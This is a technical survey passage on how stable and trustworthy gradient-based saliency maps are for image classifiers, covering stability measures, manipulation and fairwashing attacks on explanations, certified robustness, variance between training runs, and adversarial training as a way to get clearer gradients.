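A common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input, within a distance r of x:

L(x) = max ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

They restrict it to a neighbourhood because nobody expects very different inputs to have the same explanation. They say the acceptable value depends on the application.

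Ghorbani and colleagues instead compare the order of the scores, using the overlap of the top k pixels and the Spearman rank correlation. Levine, Singla and Feizi defend this choice in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), arguing that the absolute size of a score means little because software nearly always rescales maps before displaying them.

The two kinds of measure can disagree completely. Here are the results for the small network when the input moves from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01), with a noise level of 0.1 for SmoothGrad:

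| | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before | (1, 2) | (1.47, 1.53) |
| Scores after | (2, 1) | (1.53, 1.47) |
| Change in map ÷ change in input | 71 | 4 |
| Overlap of the top feature | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 |

SmoothGrad is about 18 times as stable as the other method when measured by the ratio. Both methods are as unstable as possible when measured by the order of the scores, even though the two SmoothGrad scores were almost tied to begin with. Similarly, if a thin bright line in a photograph's map shifts sideways by one pixel, the overlap can fall to zero while the map looks the same. The ratio is also flawed, because dividing every score by ten makes a method look ten times as stable.

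*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) lists several alternatives. One estimates the maximum distance between the maps of neighbouring inputs, without dividing by the distance between the inputs. Three others compare the relative change in the map with the change in the input, the network's internal representation, or its logits. The survey finds no agreement on what to call these measures. For example, some papers use "sensitivity" to mean instability, while work on Integrated Gradients uses it for a desirable axiom.

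The measured stability of a map depends as much on the choice of neighbours as on the formula. Random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst case, because random changes almost never line up with the direction that disturbs the map most. Worst-case searches, however, may find changes that never occur in practice. For such cases, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) uses a measure that only includes neighbours that are real examples from the data. This measure also works for discrete inputs, such as words, which cannot change by a small amount. It is a weaker test, but the same paper found that adding minimal white noise visibly changed the maps of popular methods.

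### Undoing a manipulation and guaranteeing stability

Smoothing can often undo a manipulation. As Dombrowski and colleagues reduced β, the map of an altered image became less like the attacker's target and more like the map of the original image. This happened with all six methods, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. A likely reason is that the attack depends on sharp bends in the output near one particular image, and averaging over a wider area mostly removes them.

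Smoothing makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it, because an attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. In 100 such attempts, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the maps resembled the target less than they did without smoothing, and that the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more visible.

Levine and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds for every possible change up to a given size, including changes that no attacker has thought of. It applies to any map whose scores lie between 0 and 1, once someone has averaged them over noisy copies of the input. Let h̄ᵢ be the averaged score of pixel i, σ the noise level, ρ the greatest length ‖δ‖ of the change, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value. Levine and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) can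 rise or fall by at most ρ/σ. Pixel i therefore stays at or above pixel j as long as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ

The factor of 2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, for example, no pixel with a score below 0.83 can overtake one with a score of 0.9.

Comparing pairs of pixels then gives a guarantee for the top K. Suppose K is 1,000 and the 600th-ranked pixel is certain to stay above the 1,400th. Then at least 600 of the original top 1,000 pixels must remain in the top 1,000. If fewer remained, at least 401 new pixels would have entered, and at least one of them would have started below rank 1,400. That pixel would have had to overtake one of the first 600, which the guarantee rules out.

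This guarantee is practically useless for ordinary SmoothGrad, rescaled so that the largest score in each copy is 1, partly because of sampling error. With the usual 50 copies of an ImageNet photograph, two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 for the test to separate them. Levine and colleagues raised the number to 8,192, but the guarantees were still too weak to use.

Their alternative, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy (the top 10%, for instance) a score of 1 and all others 0, then averages across copies. A pixel's final score is therefore the share of copies in which it ranked in the top group. The method gave meaningful guarantees for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs.

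But the guarantee covered only tiny changes. In the main ImageNet experiment, ρ was 0.03 for the whole image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The random changes of ±8 in the earlier experiment have a length of about 12 on the same scale, roughly 400 times as large. The guarantee is also stricter than necessary. When Levine and colleagues attacked the methods on CIFAR-10, a slightly relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad held up much better than SmoothGrad. Averaging squared gradients worked at least as well, even though they could prove almost nothing for that method.

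### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to a fault in the attribution methods. A raw gradient map correctly measures the network's local sensitivity for both images, so if the maps differ, the sensitivity has changed. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) describe other research that also attributes the fragility to features of the network, such as decision boundaries that are not smooth.

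This defence is sound for the raw gradient. In the two-halves example, the output after the change is seven times as sensitive to u·x as to v·x, so a map that still showed equal brightness would be wrong. The defence is weaker for other methods. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule do not compute the network's derivatives, so their maps can't be defended as correct derivatives before or after the change. Integrated Gradients was steadier than the raw gradient on the same network and photographs, so how much a map changes must depend partly on the method.

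Fragile predictions do not fully explain fragile maps. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the direction of input change that most disturbs a map can be at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of a handwritten-digit network trained to resist attacks on its predictions. Its maps kept 58.5% of their top pixels, only slightly more than the 57.3% for an ordinary network.

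In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to how researchers choose similar inputs, because two images that look alike to a person may not be alike for the network. For one of their images, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. A stable map would then be misleading, because the network's behaviour has changed. Most stability tests already require the predicted class to stay the same, but the score for that class can still change considerably.

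They therefore count an input x′ as similar to x only if it is close to x and its logit for the predicted class differs from x's by at most a chosen amount. They train a separate generator network for each image to produce such inputs, and the stability score is the average distance between the maps for these inputs and the original map. They tested the measure on well-trained and badly trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, while an older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

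However, a consistent ranking is a weak argument because the new measure uses absolute distances between maps. A method that always produces small scores would therefore rank well on every network. The examples that Kiourti and colleagues display also allowed the logit to differ by up to 5. An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of the class by about 148 if the other logits stay the same.

Changes in the output also do not explain the manipulated maps. The images by Dombrowski and colleagues changed the outputs by about 0.001, which easily meets the logit requirement, yet their maps are completely different. A network can reach the same score from different parts of an image. A change in the map is an error only if the reader expects the map to show something that stayed the same.

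### Checking a map before using it

For most users, random variation in the image is a more realistic concern than an attacker. To measure its effect, they can compute maps for several copies of the image, each altered about as much as the camera or scanner would alter it, and leave out copies that noticeably change the logits. The share of the remaining copies in which a region ranks near the top is more informative than its score in a single map. If two regions keep swapping places, their relative order is unreliable. Comparing regions instead of single pixels also avoids counting a one-pixel shift as a disagreement.

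Stability alone should not decide the choice of method. In tests by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by checking whether removing sets of features with higher total scores changes the output more. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were less stable but had higher fidelity.

Saliency maps should be read more cautiously when the person who supplies the image benefits from a particular explanation. An unchanged prediction does not rule out tampering, because these attacks are designed to preserve the prediction. Comparing the raw map with a smoothed one can reveal some manipulations, but the two maps also differ for ordinary photographs, so a difference alone does not prove tampering.

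## Can two networks with the same predictions give different maps?

Two networks can agree on nearly every prediction and still give different maps for the same image, because their gradients can differ. This happens in ordinary training, without anyone trying to deceive.

### Training the same network again

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this affects the maps. They trained 30 copies of a small residual network, ResNet18, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the copies reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each test image, Woerl and colleagues computed the logit gradient in every network, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each pixel's score across the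 networks. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of these two lists:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The average was 0.59, so the part of the map that varied between networks was about 70% larger than the part they shared. At that ratio, the maps of two networks have a cosine similarity of about 0.26. For a photograph of a golf ball, one network's map highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the average map, though Woerl and colleagues chose this example for its variability.

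In a separate comparison, starting all the networks from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so random choices during training also matter. In tests on pictures of clothing, wider networks had steadier maps, while depth, ReLU units and max-pooling made the maps more variable.

Other attribution methods also varied between runs. These are the ratios for ResNet18:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
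|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

SmoothGrad helps little because it averages over nearby inputs within one network. If one network responds to a dog's ears for all of these inputs and another responds to its muzzle, averaging doesn't remove the difference. Grad-CAM does best, but part of its lead may come from the measure. Standard Grad-CAM maps have no negative scores, so even unrelated maps have a positive average. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7.

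Averaging over networks reduces the variation. With n networks the ratio grows by a factor of √n, so 30 networks raise the raw gradient's ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. This requires training 30 networks, and the average still depends on the architecture and the training settings.

The averaged map is the exact gradient of the networks' average logit, so it explains the group rather than any single network. This suits a pathologist who wants to know which features of a tissue sample predict the outcome, but not an auditor who has to examine one particular network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that differences between retrained models may be real differences in behaviour. For raw gradients they always are, because each map is the correct derivative of its own network.

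Studies outside image classification find the same problem. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that, in deep networks trained on molecular data, some molecules near the top of the SHAP ranking in one run fell to the bottom half in another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that a tree-based model and a linear model may reject the same applicant but imply different advice about what the applicant should change. Coarser summaries can be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how networks rank whole image regions, and most of its correlations remained highly stable across training runs.

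### Adding the same function to every logit

Two networks can even have identical probabilities for every possible input and still have different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. The softmax then multiplies its numerator and its denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

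exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

No probability changes, but every logit gradient changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

Suppose again that the small network supplies the logit of class A and that class B's logit is fixed at 0. Adding g = 3x₁ − 2x₂ to both gives these gradients at (1, 0.5):

| Gradient of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Logit of B | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
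| Logit of A minus logit of B | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Log-probability of A | (0.27, 0.54) | (0.27, 0.54) |

The map for class A's logit now gives x₂ a score of 0, although the network's decisions depend on x₂ exactly as before. Maps for logit differences and log-probabilities don't change, because g cancels in both. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) demonstrates the problem on a real classifier, VGG19. After the network was altered, Grad-CAM maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of a football, while maps based on the softmax outputs stayed the same.

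Nobody adds such a function in ordinary training, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain g. Some of the variation that Woerl and colleagues measured in logit gradients may therefore have no effect on any prediction.

Both alternatives have drawbacks. A logit difference requires the user to choose a rival class, and the log-probability gradient shrinks as the network becomes certain. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradient of a log-probability can change greatly while the log-probability itself barely changes. For example, adding the ripple 0.001·sin(1000x₁) changes the log-probability by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. SmoothGrad would average such a ripple away, but it would not remove a smooth g from a logit gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour,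 2026) also uses log-probabilities, but to match the theory of how networks train.

### A hidden model of the images

If the logit gradient can be anything, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation treats the logits as a description of how common each image is:

p(x, class i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Calculating the class probabilities from this density by Bayes' rule gives the softmax again. If all classes are equally common, then

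∇ log p(x | class i) = ∇fᵢ(x)

because Z does not depend on x. The logit gradient is then the direction that makes the image more typical of class i under this implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that gradients look structured when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images in the class.

An input can be strong evidence for a class without being typical of it. Suppose a single feature x is normally distributed around 1 in class A and around −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The logits x and −x give the correct class probabilities, and so do −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2, which are also the log densities of x in each class, up to a constant. At x = 3, the gradient of A's logit is 1 in the first case and −2 in the second. Raising x from there makes class A more probable but moves the input further from a typical member of A.

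To test the proposal, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of a residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that pulled its implicit density towards the real one, another had a term that pushed it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then followed each network's gradients from random inputs to generate images of given classes, and checked whether an independent classifier recognised them.

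| Extra training term | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Towards the real density | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Away from the real density | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern, and were noisiest in the network trained away from the real density and clearest in the one trained towards it and the one with the penalty. Maps from these two networks identified pixels that the ordinary network did not need better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Another network's gradient cannot measure the ordinary network's local sensitivity more accurately, so these maps probably do better because they locate the object.

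The network trained with the penalty complicates the hypothesis, because it generated the most recognisable images even though its training included no term for the density. The penalty may improve the density indirectly, or smoother gradients may improve both the maps and the generated images. Srinivas and Fleuret leave this open, and also why ordinary training should produce a realistic density at all. They advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions.

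### Shifting the data and correcting the bias

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compare two networks that differ only in how they code the image. They add a constant m to every input and change each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, where w holds the unit's weights. The shift cancels:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Every activation, output and gradient therefore stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

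In the small network, subtracting 1 from both features changes the input from (1, 0.5) to (0, −0.5) and the first unit's bias from −1 to 2. The second unit's bias stays at 0 because its weights sum to zero. If 0 originally meant black and 1 white, black is now −1 and white is 0.

| Method | Original coding | Shifted coding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
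| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a handwritten-digit network with 98.3% accuracy. Raw gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed, while gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

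Integrated Gradients fails here because its zero baseline represents black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps are computed relative to different images. If the baseline shifts by m along with the data, the path crosses the same linear regions and the scores cannot change. Shifting the baseline does not help gradient × input, which always measures from zero.

Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the constant with a faint drawing of a cat, added to every image. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline as well, and the cat appeared in the map of a digit. The black baseline does not contain the cat, so the cat counts as part of the difference between input and baseline. PatternAttribution still passed because it relies on covariances, which a fixed shift does not change. A user would notice a cat in a map of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that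 a badly chosen reference could go unnoticed in audio or text.

### Directions that the data leave open

A trained network can also be altered so that it keeps nearly all its accuracy but produces misleading maps. Heo, Joo and Moon showed this in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), Anders, Pasliev and colleagues produced networks whose maps showed the number 42 for test images of clothing and everyday objects. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the same altered network gave misleading maps with raw gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Anders and colleagues warn that a bank could use such a network to hide that its loan decisions depend on gender.

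Suppose feature x₂ is always exactly twice x₁, and the correct output is x₁. All the data then lie on a line in the direction (1, 2), which is the data manifold in this example. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ is right on every example as long as w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.6) all satisfy this, so the gradient can attribute the output entirely to x₁, entirely to x₂, or give x₁ a negative score. These weights differ only in the direction (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the line, and the data can't distinguish the models because they don't vary in that direction.

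Ordinary training leaves this direction to chance. Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear model only by multiples of the training inputs, so here it can move them only along (1, 2). A run that starts at (0.5, 0) ends at (0.6, 0.2), and a run that starts at (0, 1) ends at (−0.2, 0.6). The difference comes entirely from the starting weights. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, would remove it in a linear model, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

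Anders and colleagues prove a general version for curved manifolds. The manifold has d dimensions, the input has D features, and all scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For any chosen map, there is a classifier that agrees with the original everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient matches the map with a mean squared error of at most d/D. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so d/D is small. Switching to log-probabilities doesn't prevent this, because the classifiers need to agree only on the manifold.

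The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, not that ordinary training produces one. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured where the gradients of ordinary networks point. They generated each image of a digit from ten numbers, so the manifold had 10 dimensions among 1,024 pixels and they could calculate its tangent space, the set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. The part of the gradient in the tangent space had on average 31% of the gradient's full length, compared with 10% for a random direction. The perpendicular part still had about 95% of the full length. The share in the tangent space rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

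### Projecting the gradient onto the manifold

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient in the tangent space. In the line example, the gradients (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6) both become (0.2, 0.4), so the two runs agree. In their experiments, projection made the maps of the original and altered networks look similar and reduced the noise. An attacker who knew about the projection could still try to manipulate the projected maps, but with much less success.

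The tangent space is hard to find. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few similar images for that, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. Bordt and colleagues note that the best image generators of this kind need nearly as many internal numbers as the image has pixels. The estimated tangent space then contains almost every direction, so projection removes almost nothing.

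A clean projected map is also weak evidence about the network. Bordt and colleagues observe that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, because it corresponds to a realistic change in the image. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Projection can also remove the direction that separates the classes. In the suppressor example, where x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, the data lie on two parallel lines in the direction (1, 1), one for each class. The gradient of the perfect model x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to both lines, so its projection onto them is (0, 0). This all-zero map is correct about small realistic changes, since moving along a line never changes the class, but it doesn't show what separates the classes.

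## Can a network be trained to have clearer and steadier gradients?

Projection onto the data manifold changes the map and leaves the network as it is. The alternative is to train the network differently, so that its ordinary gradient is already clear. Adversarial training has this effect, although researchers developed it to stop tiny changes to an image from reversing the prediction. For each training image x, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and it minimises the average of

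max L(x + δ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where L is the training loss and the budget ε limits the change to each pixel value.

### Maps that follow outlines

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, after only clipping and rescaling. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and also reported that Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen a similar effect in digit and character recognition after penalising large input gradients.

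Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a saliency map resembles its image. They found that the resemblance increases with robustness, and that this effect is stronger in more linear networks. The link is exact in a linear model w·x. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which equals the image's length times the absolute cosine similarity between the image and the gradient w. An image that is harder to push across the boundary therefore has a map that looks more like it.

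Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured sparsity, the concentration of a map's scores on few pixels. They showed theoretically that adversarial training tends to give one-layer networks sparse Integrated Gradients scores, and they found the same effect in convolutional networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

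*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same pattern in face-recognition networks. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. The paper studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained network, and it cites evidence that these attacks work better when the gradients align with the meaningful parts of the data. Clearer gradients can therefore reduce privacy.

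### Why a per-pixel budget favours sparse gradients

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ. As in the earlier attack on a weighted sum, the most harmful change moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which gives

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε·‖∇L(x)‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute derivatives. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on this sum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly, and used this view to generate adversarial examples quickly.

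Suppose the small network supplies the logit of one class and the other logit is fixed at 0. At (1, 0.5), the loss is 0.313 and its gradient is about (−0.27, −0.54). For ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a worst loss of 0.394. The actual worst loss is 0.403, at (0.9, 0.4).

To see why this penalty favours sparsity, take the example from the previous section in which x₂ is always twice x₁ and the correct output is x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly:

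| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, they can move the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the weights (0, 0.5) are safest. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change, they can move the output by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, and (0.2, 0.4) is safest. The per-feature limit produces the sparse map, which gives x₁ a score of 0 even though x₁ contains the same information as x₂. A sparse map can therefore be correct to omit redundant evidence, because the network does not use it.

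The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, but most saliency maps show the gradient of a logit. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the map, but it doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so adversarial training does not constrain that function.

### A proof for networks with one hidden layer

The first-order argument does not establish what a trained network looks like. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more rigorous version for two classes and one hidden layer of ReLU units. They study networks that minimise

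average loss + ε·V + λ·(sum of squared weights)/2

where V is the average distance that an attacker could push the output towards the wrong class, divided by ε. The last term is weight decay. They let the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink. With n examples, for instance, the network could have n hidden units and ε = λ = 1/n^(1/3). A subsequence of the best networks then converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss that also minimises

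E‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α·C(f)

among all such functions. Here C(f) measures the smallest weights that can represent f, and α is the limit of λ/ε.

The argument for sparsity relies on the known tendency of ℓ1 penalties to set values to zero, because the theorem does not prove sparsity directly. According to Lunk and colleagues, the gradient should be zero at many inputs and sparse at the rest, which lie near the decision boundary. A perfectly trained network of this kind would therefore give a blank map for many confident predictions.

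The result is also trivial unless several functions tie for the lowest expected loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the class probabilities determine the best output wherever both classes occur, so no tie is possible there. The proof assumes that data occur throughout the input region, which rules out images that lie on a thin manifold. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, and the theorem does not cover deep networks.

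In experiments on deep networks, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 five times per budget and examined existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Even small budgets, which barely affected accuracy, lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm and increased the share of derivatives close to zero. That share would also rise if every derivative shrank by the same factor, so they also measured Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its length and is unaffected by rescaling. Hoyer sparsity rose with the budget too. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's overall length increased it, which supports the ℓ1 explanation.

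### Why the remaining gradient looks meaningful

Sparsity cannot explain why the maps are recognisable, because a few bright pixels scattered at random would be just as sparse as an outline. Srinivas and colleagues also found recognisable gradients after training methods that do not favour sparsity, including a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. They attribute the recognisable gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that changes leading away from realistic images affect the output less than realistic changes do.

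The penalty splits into two parts, because the component of the gradient along the data manifold is perpendicular to the component that leads off it:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

Regularisation can shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient without worsening the fit to the training data, which never vary in that direction, but shrinking the on-manifold part makes the classes harder to separate. Moderate regularisation should therefore remove mainly the off-manifold part, and what remains corresponds to a realistic change in the image.

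Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very weak normal noise, off-manifold robustness and a gradient along the manifold are the same property. This follows almost directly from the first-order approximation. They support the harder claim, that robust training produces this property, with experiments and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of it.

They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of regularisation and compared its gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make an image more typical of its class. Three stages appeared:

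- With little regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to realistic ones, and their gradients looked like noise.
- With moderate regularisation, only the off-manifold sensitivity fell. The networks stayed accurate and their gradients most resembled the generator's.
- With strong regularisation, the sensitivity to realistic changes fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the resemblance declined.

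More robustness therefore does not always give a clearer map.

Srinivas and colleagues also claim that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on distractors, the parts of an image that are independent of the class. This holds only if the distractor is also independent of the noise in the informative features. In the suppressor model x₁ − x₂, for example, x₂ is independent of the class, but the best classifier needs it and has a gradient of −1 with respect to it. Srinivas and colleagues tested their claim on images of digits accompanied by an uninformative letter A. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

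### Penalties, smooth units and large learning rates

Adversarial training is slow because it searches for a harmful change to the input at every step. In their 2026 work on implicit regularisation, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared it with five alternatives on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured how far an attacker could turn the map's direction by slightly changing the image, and deducted for any change in the log-probabilities. A score of 0 means no change, and the maximum is about 2.

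| Training | Accuracy: ResNet50 / vision transformer | Map change: ResNet50 / vision transformer | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% / 67% | 0.61 / 0.11 | None |
| Adversarial | 78% / 68% | 0.21 / 0.08 | Extra forward and backward pass |
| Penalty on squared gradient | 84% / 74% | 0.11 / 0.08 | About 4 times the training time |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% / 66% | 0.30 / 0.10 | Extra forward and backward pass |
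| Smooth units from the start | 75% / 63% | 0.10 / 0.07 | None |
| Smooth units after training | 10% / 59% | 0.00 / 0.06 | None |
| Large learning rate | 83% / 73% | 0.10 / 0.07 | None |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for harmful changes to the weights rather than to the image. The ResNet50 with smooth units added after training had perfectly steady maps, but it classified no better than chance. Using the smooth units only to compute the map, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, avoids this loss of accuracy.

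The large learning rate works because it rules out some solutions. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½aw², where w is a weight and a is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, the steps grow and training leaves the minimum. A larger η therefore restricts training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

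A loss that is flat with respect to the weights is also flat with respect to the input, because a small change to the image affects the first layer in the same way as a suitable small change to that layer's weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a link between flatness in the weights and curvature with respect to the input, but they assume a smooth loss, training near convergence and a condition on how the layers scale. Their networks were trained from scratch on a small data set. The higher accuracy may also mean that the ordinary networks' learning rate was too low. Maps based on a transformer's attention weights often did not improve.

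The gradient penalty in this comparison limits the size of the gradient, although it is called curvature regularisation. Levine and colleagues penalised changes in the gradient more directly, by adding a loss term for the difference between the maps of an image and of a copy altered to change the map. For a small change δ to the image, this difference is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so the term acts on curvature. It made the maps considerably steadier with little effect on accuracy, and also made the maps of unaltered images clearer.

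### Adversarial training with blurred feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, an added layer blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. The study compares ordinary, adversarial, and smoothed adversarial training on clothing (Fashion MNIST), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The results for raw gradients, in that order, are:

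| Measure | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Sparsity (Gini index, higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Instability relative to the output (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier when random noise altered the image, and smoothing made them steadier still. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy, by more than 25 percentage points on Imagenette, where sparsity rose by only 0.02.

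The study also reports a trade-off. Instability relative to the output, measured as the change in the map divided by the change in the logits, increased on all three data sets. Smoothing reversed part of the increase on Fashion MNIST and Imagenette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map itself has become steadier. The higher ratio still means that maps and outputs no longer change in proportion, which matters to a user who expects similar outputs to have similar explanations.

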